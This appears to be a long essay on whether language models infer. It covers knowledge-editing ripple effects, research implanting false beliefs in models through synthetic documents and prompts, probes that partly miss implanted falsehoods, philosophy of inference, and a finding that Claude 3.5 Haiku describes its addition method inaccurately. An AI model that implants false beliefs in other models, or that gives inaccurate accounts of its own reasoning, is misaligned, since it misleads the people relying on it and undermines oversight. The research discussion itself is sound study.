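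The simplified formula suggests why. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" probably produce similar activations, so an edit for one also affects the other. A question about Nicholas starts from a different activation, even though it follows just as surely from the edit that he is Prince's brother. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that ripple effects come mainly from correlations among a model's internal states. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates them to how similarly training on each of two facts would change the weights. If these explanations are right, an edit spreads to facts that the network represents similarly, which may not be the facts that follow from the edit.

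In most failures, the edit still changed the model's response. In samples of 200 failures, the model gave its original answer in no more than 32% of cases. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, when edited with ROME, gave its original answer in about a fifth of the failures.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME did better on larger ones. Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. In 2025 experiments on implanting beliefs, Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, then a leading method, on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a false fact but did not get the model to reason from it in related tasks. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the method links one subject to one object, so they had to break a detailed story into single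 sentences.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, which uses chains of logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. High scores for such a method would be weaker evidence that networks make inferences among their internal representations, because the method gets the consequences from rules outside the network.

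### Implanting a false belief with documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted beliefs in models by training them on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is 350 °F. The researchers compared this method, which they call synthetic document finetuning, with AlphaEdit and with system prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

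Researchers used three kinds of test to see whether models reasoned from 24 false facts. The first was a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second was a question about a direct consequence, such as safety procedures in commercial bakeries. The third was a rough estimate that took several steps of reasoning from the fact, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, which wear out sooner at higher temperatures. Both the documents and the prompts usually led the model to apply the false fact. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

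This is better evidence of revision than the tests of single edits provide. But Slocum and colleagues wrote the documents from a long description of a world in which the fact was true, and the description included some of the fact's implications. They included these partly because a bare fact leaves much open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the year might change length, or something else might keep it the same. When they replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the description, models answered direct questions about as well but were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. The models may therefore have learned some consequences from the text instead of inferring them. Researchers could test this by leaving a particular consequence out of every document and then asking the models about it.

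Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models' implanted beliefs by telling the models that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in a passage based on the belief, and having another model argue against it over four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept their implanted beliefs, unless these contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

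It is debatable whether holding on to a false belief in this way is a success. Slocum and colleagues wanted implanted facts to behave like genuine knowledge, and by that standard it is. But a reasoner should give up a premise that conflicts with much else it knows, especially when someone points out the contradictions. A belief can influence many conclusions without changing in response to evidence that ought to overturn it. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on belief in the implanted facts. In one case, the model noted that 350 °F was the usual advice and still chose 450 °F.

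Probes also gave mixed results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five invented events dated earlier. The researchers note that a probe may detect the unusual wording of the documents rather than the model's disbelief.

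### A premise in the prompt and a premise in the weights

Cohen and colleagues also tried giving the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the model's weights. GPT-3's average accuracy was then between 78% and 90% on their three sets of edits. With LLaMA, the same approach beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. But GPT-3's accuracy on logical generalisation was only about a third on two of the three sets. A sample of its responses suggests that this was partly because it often declined to answer.

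| How researchers changed the premise | Do models reason from it? | Do they keep it under challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| convincing prompt | usually | often not |
| AlphaEdit | seldom | often not |
| synthetic documents | usually | usually, if it is plausible |

Slocum and colleagues' results for prompts are not evidence against inference. People can suppose that cakes bake at 450 °F, work out what would follow, and then drop the supposition. Their conclusions are inferences even though they never believed the premise. For revision, it matters more that the conclusions disappear when people drop the supposition, which is easy to test when the premise is in a model's prompt. The model also has the premise available as an internal state while it answers, as it did when it could combine two facts given in a prompt but not two facts stored in its weights.

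Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the stability of a belief. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, then put new false facts in the tag. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

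In the harder tests, when the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, so its low score does not mean that it seldom reasoned from the facts. Clouseau could likewise reason from an informant's claim while making clear that it was only the informant's. The trained model reasoned from many facts nearly as often as models trained on documents about each fact, but it gave them up more easily when the user pushed back.

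Sutradhar and Roger also examined which words the activations disposed the model to say, using the technique Gurnee and colleagues had used to find "spider" in Claude. When the original model received a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" became more prominent in its middle layers. In the trained model, false facts in the tag looked like true ones. The model may have believed them, or the training may have taught it to stop marking anything in the tag as false. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that optimising for their own measure makes the scores harder to trust.

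### Probabilities that fit together

All these tests ask whether a model gives a different answer, but a premise often makes a conclusion only more or less probable. Suppose a model gives a wet street a probability of 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. Its overall probability for a wet street should then be

P(wet) = 0.9 × P(rain) + 0.1 × (1 − P(rain))

Suppose a street has a 0.9 probability of being wet if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the forecast probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of a wet street should rise from 0.26 to 0.74. Cohen and colleagues scored only the text of a model's answers, so their test would miss a change in probability too small to change the answer.

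A simpler check is whether probabilities given at one moment are consistent with each other. For example, the probability of rain must equal the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' judgements often broke such rules, in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which participants read about Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student. In one version, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

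Some psychologists attribute many of the errors in people's probability estimates to a drift towards the middle of the scale. Suppose someone reports 0.8p + 0.1 whenever the right probability is p. If the right probability is 0.4 for rain with wind and 0.2 for rain without wind, then it is 0.6 for rain. The person will report 0.42 and 0.26 for the two cases, which add up to 0.68, but 0.58 for rain. These reports are incoherent, even though the same formula produces each of them from the right probability.

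The same person could still revise correctly. After the forecast, their reported probability of rain would rise by 0.48 and that of a wet street by 0.384, which is 0.8 times as much, as it should be. So a model's incoherent probabilities do not show that it fails to revise its conclusions. To test whether it revises them correctly, researchers would have to change its probability for a premise and measure how much its probability for the conclusion changes.

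## Whether inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) holds that to infer is to take one's premises to support a conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. In his example, someone wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. They conclude that the streets are wet and choose their shoes accordingly. On this influential view, if a language model raised its probability for a wet street by the right amount after a forecast of rain, that would still not be an inference.

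### What the condition excludes

The condition excludes cases in which one thought merely triggers another. Valaris (2020), in *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, describes Jacinta, who hears the doorbell and comes to believe that Amit is home. She may have inferred this, or she may believe it out of habit or because odd wiring in her brain produces the belief whenever a doorbell rings. If Amit is the only person who ever rings, the sound supports the belief however she formed it, so support alone does not make it an inference.

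Requiring that the first thought cause the second directly does not help either. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" immediately causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. Boghossian says the man has not inferred the second thought from the first. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, replies that the story leaves out too much to be sure of this. The man might regard his own fun as an anomaly and infer from this that other people are suffering.

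Boghossian argues that the condition explains two other facts about inference. Hearing that an inference was not deductively valid bothers a mathematician but not a scientist, and this seems to be because they took the premises to bear on the conclusion in different ways. And an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them, because they can't see without a proof that the axioms support it. A network would learn to go directly from the axioms to the theorem if its training text often stated one after the other. This transition would never lead from truth to falsehood, but few people would call it an inference.

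The condition that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion applies only to conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person. Boghossian allows that automatic reasoning may consist of a state that encodes a rule, together with a mechanism that produces the conclusion. A network could therefore reason automatically without meeting the condition.

### Carroll's regress

The simplest reading of the condition is that taking is a belief. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue of 1895, shows why this causes trouble. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

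- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, adds this as premise C, and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

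The same regress arises if the person in the rain example needs a further belief that the two premises support the conclusion. If that belief is another premise, combining it with the first two is an inference that requires its own taking belief. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, conclude that any inference would then need infinitely many premises or infinitely many earlier inferences. One could reply that the belief is a background belief, not a premise. Boghossian objects that a premise differs from a background belief because the reasoner bases the conclusion on the premise, and the account was supposed to explain basing.

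Even without the regress, the belief that the premises support the conclusion needs a justification. Suppose a detective infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. The detective's belief that the fingerprints support this conclusion seems to come from an earlier inference from a general principle about fingerprints. Such a belief also seems too sophisticated for many reasoners. In Boghossian's example, a child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle leaning against a tree and reasons that the friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, so he must be behind the hedge. The child may have no concept of one proposition supporting another.

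The regress also limits what researchers could show by finding a taking belief inside a network. Even if they found a state that represents "rain supports wet streets", the network would still have to get from that state and its state for rain to its state for wet streets. At some point the weights must simply cause a transition, as the connections between neurons must in a person.

### Taking without a further belief

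Some philosophers instead understand taking as an intuition: it seems to the thinker that the premises support the conclusion. Something can still seem true to a person who has learned that it is false, such as that there are more whole numbers than even numbers. An intuition does not need a justification, which removes the detective's problem. Boghossian still doubts that an intuition about one conditional can explain why someone is permitted to draw the conclusion, unless the person infers from that intuition that the pattern of reasoning is valid.

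To meet this requirement, a network would need a state that varies with whether the premises seem to support the conclusion and helps produce that conclusion. The direction for validity that researchers found in language models' activations is a candidate, since changing the activations along it changes the models' judgements of arguments. But those models were judging arguments that someone else had written, so the experiment does not show that such a state operates when a model draws its own conclusion.

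A second proposal is that taking premises to support a conclusion is a disposition. On one version, people do this if they would cite those premises when asked. Boghossian replies that what people would say later is evidence of their reasons but cannot make something their reason. On another version, they are disposed to conform to a rule such as modus ponens. He objects that a disposition covers a finite number of cases while the rule covers an infinite number, and that following a rule should explain why someone has the disposition. Almost any trained network would satisfy this second version, including one that had merely learned to associate rain with wet streets.

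Boghossian prefers the idea that inferring is following a rule. Someone who follows the rule "answer every email immediately" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule seems to include taking one thing to support another. The idea would also explain why people can reason in the same way about subjects they don't understand. Someone who knows nothing about the physics of Malament-Hogarth space-times can still see that if no such space-time has a Cauchy surface, and this is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then it has no Cauchy surface.

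But a rule has to guide the person who follows it. If it does so because the person represents it, then someone following a rule to answer emails must recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that the rule requires an answer, which is itself an inference. Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as something that cannot be analysed in simpler terms. He suggests that reasoning may therefore be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is. If so, it is hard to see how measuring a network's weights and activations could establish that it infers, but a brain scan would face the same difficulty.

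### Accounts that drop the condition

Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious mechanisms cannot satisfy the taking condition, but concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference.

McHugh and Way consider an argument for the taking condition. It would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. The taking condition would explain the oddity, because you would be contradicting yourself. But they think a weaker condition would explain it too, namely that nobody infers a conclusion from premises they take not to support it. A network with no representation of support would meet the weaker condition automatically. A language model might not, if it produced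 text denying that horoscopes are evidence and still relied on one in its next answer.

Siegel argues from cases in which people do not know what they are responding to. Someone in a queue at the post office comes to think that the clerk is kind, in response to her tone of voice, her expressions and how she handles the packages, but could not name any of these. In another case, someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is yucky, responding without knowing it to the salt, the grease, some moral arguments against eating meat, and a disliked acquaintance's love of pepperoni. How reasonable each conclusion is depends on what the person is responding to, and Siegel regards this dependence as the mark of inference.

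Siegel holds that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, whereas associating is a response to a concept. Someone who notices at dusk that the sky is growing dark may remember to buy lightbulbs because the concept of darkness brings light to mind. Any other thought about darkness could have had the same effect. This suggests testing a network with "there is salt on the table" and "there is no salt on the table", which both contain the concept of salt. A network that merely associates salt with pepper should respond to both sentences in much the same way, but one that infers whether there is pepper on the table should respond to them differently. The test cannot establish everything Siegel asks for, because she is concerned with inferences that make a person more or less rational, and sets aside those in early vision, which do not.

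McHugh and Way (2017), in *What is Reasoning?*, instead require that reasoning aim at getting things right, which for beliefs means truth. They discuss John Broome's example of a rule that takes a person from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the snow will melt" to the belief that they hear trumpets. Broome would count anyone who derives the belief by this rule as reasoning. McHugh and Way reply that someone might follow the rule for a laugh, without aiming at truth. People who use a bad pattern of argument can still have this aim, as they show when they stop using the pattern after learning that it does not preserve truth.

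A thing can have a purpose because someone designed it, like a knife, or because of selection, like a heart. McHugh and Way think reasoning is more like building a house, where the builder's aim regulates the activity throughout. Training that favours correct answers might give a network's transitions a purpose in the way selection gives one to a heart. To meet McHugh and Way's requirement, the network would also need something that makes it abandon a pattern of transitions when it detects, while running, that the pattern fails. A language model that retracts a faulty step in its written reasoning does something similar, though it may only be imitating corrections in its training text. Hlobil (2018) argues in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough* that McHugh and Way's account does not satisfactorily explain what is wrong with reasoning in a way one believes to be bad.

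In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds*, Cameron Buckner looks for the minimum requirements for rational inference and thinks that animals without language can meet them. His evidence includes elephants that distinguish the Maasai men who sometimes kill them from groups of people who are no threat, and lions that have learned that giraffes can get stuck in a sandy river bed. Buckner treats such inferences as judgements of similarity. For him, a lion's judgement is rational if it depends on how the lion represents the situation and the features it relies on fit the environment. He also looks for some control over these judgements, which an animal might show by declining a choice when it is unsure.

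Hinton's family-tree network and the networks that learned about plants and animals already based their conclusions on learned similarities that fitted the small domains they were trained on, but they had no comparable control over whether to answer. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, tries to preserve a version of the taking condition for animals, in which taking the premises to support the conclusion requires no reflection.

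### Plus and quus

If inferring means following a rule, there must be a fact about which rule the reasoner is following. Saul Kripke challenged this assumption in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

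Every sum the person has done fits both functions, so past answers cannot show that 125 is right and 5 is wrong. The person's dispositions do not settle which answer is right either. Someone who tends to forget to carry is disposed to answer 115. If dispositions determined which function a person meant, this person would be calculating an unusual function correctly and could never make a mistake. Boghossian notes that the same problem arises for inference, since a person's past inferences also fit an altered version of modus ponens that differs from the real rule in cases too complex for anyone to consider.

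Wu and colleagues' network, whose shortcut failed in programs of unusual length, is a real example. One could say that it follows the right rule but sometimes makes mistakes, or that it perfectly follows a different rule with an exception for such programs. Kripke observed that what counts as a malfunction in an ordinary machine depends on what its designer intended. Nobody designed the rule this network follows, but its training had an objective, which might supply the standard for what counts as a mistake.

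The case for this view is that training changes the weights whenever the network's answer differs from the correct one. So a network trained to add fails at what training selected it to do when it gives a wrong sum, much as a heart fails when it stops pumping. The view also partly meets Boghossian's demand that a rule explain a thinker's dispositions, since the network acquired its dispositions because they produced correct sums.

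However, the training examples are finite too. If they contained only numbers below 57, plus and quus would give the same error on every example, and training could not have favoured one over the other. A developer could reply that the correct answers came from a program for addition, but the standard would then depend on what the developer meant by addition, and Kripke's question applies to the developer too.

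Whether training sets a standard for correct inference also depends on the objective. Most of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text. If the text is the homework of a child who forgets to carry, the best prediction for 68 + 57 is 115, and 125 counts as an error. Later training with checked answers sets a better standard because it rejects 115. Even then, the objective may give people a standard for judging the network without guiding the network itself, since its answers are no longer compared with correct ones after training.

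Looking inside the network helps somewhat. If it handles every column of digits by the same process, the natural interpretation is that it adds, because computing quus would require an extra mechanism for large numbers. A sceptic could reinterpret the mechanism too, but could do the same with a human brain, so Kripke's problem is a poor reason to deny that networks in particular follow rules.

### Giving and asking for reasons

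Robert Brandom finds the standard in a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he contrasts people with a parrot that has learned to say "that's red" when it sees something red. The parrot lacks the concept of red because it does not treat "that's red" as a reason to say that the thing is coloured or as ruling out that it is green. People who make a claim in earnest commit themselves to what follows from it, and others may ask what entitles them to the claim. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, and so treat some inferences as good and others as bad.

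On this view, the step from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal" is good because of what the words mean in the practice, and it does not need the additional thought that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. The conditional "if it is a dog, it is an animal" lets people state and dispute an inference they were already making.

Language models do far better than the parrot by Brandom's criteria. They can usually say what follows from a claim, give reasons for it when asked, and withdraw it when someone shows that it conflicts with another. A supporter can argue that doing these things is taking part in the practice, whatever goes on inside the participant. An opponent can reply that commitments have to last. People who make a claim today can expect to be held to it tomorrow, whereas a model may defend a claim in one conversation and deny it in the next, with no record of the change. It may also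 withdraw a correct claim just because the user objects.

The opponent's argument is weaker against a model that keeps a memory of its conversations, so it may be an objection to how people use these models more than to the models themselves. But Brandom's view does not fit easily with a search for inferences among internal states. On his account, a transition inside a network or a brain can help a participant make the right moves, but it counts as an inference only because of the practice.

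### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Thomas Hofweber and colleagues ask in *Are language models rational?* (2024) whether norms of coherence, such as the norm against contradictory beliefs, apply to language models. They begin with two obstacles. First, models learn from text by many writers who contradict one another, so it is unclear why the models' beliefs should be consistent. Second, norms about degrees of belief make sense only if models have degrees of belief, and a model's probabilities are for words. If a model gives "wet" a probability of 0.1 after "the street is", this does not mean that it thinks the street is probably dry, because "long" and "closed" are also likely continuations.

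Hofweber and colleagues propose to deal with the second obstacle by linking belief to assent, which lets them derive a model's strength of belief from its next-word probabilities. In simplified form, one asks the model whether a claim is true and measures the probability it assigns to "yes". But this probability can change with the wording of the question, so a model might have several degrees of belief in one claim. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others.

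The obstacle posed by inconsistent text is most serious for a model trained only to predict, since a good prediction of an inconsistent text will be inconsistent too. It matters less if later training rewards true answers, because two contradictory answers cannot both be true. This point is close to McHugh and Way's idea that the aim of truth sets the standards for reasoning. It also bears on Siegel's account, because if a model ought to be coherent, its transitions can make it more or less rational even if it never takes one claim to support another.

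### How a model adds and how it explains its addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that reached "Austin" through Texas, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced two main paths to this answer. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

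Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but separately learned to add by whatever method worked in training. The last-digit step is fairly general, since they also found the model using it on text that contained no explicit sum. It is a partial rule, like those other researchers have found in models' arithmetic.

Boghossian requires reasoners to know, or be able to find out, why they reach a conclusion. The mismatch seems to show that the model does not know this, but its explanation is right about the premises, 36 and 59, and wrong only about the method. Boghossian accepts that people often cannot say exactly how their premises support a conclusion. He also denies that what people would say makes something their reason, so a mistaken explanation does not prove that they had no reason. The mismatch does make a model's own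 explanations poor evidence that it takes its premises to support its conclusion, since it can explain addition correctly without describing how it added.

People make similar mistakes. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When participants were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident, and many soon found this solution. Most of them did not mention the moving cord when they explained how they had thought of the solution. One participant, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

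In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cited this experiment and reported one of their own. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. That choice may not have been an inference. But Maier's participants used what they saw to solve a problem, and most people would say they worked out the solution.

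If a mistaken explanation does not show that those participants failed to infer, it does not show that Haiku failed to either. But people can also work through a sum on paper, following each step of the method they describe. A language model can write out the same steps, and changing a written carry would test whether its answer depends on them.
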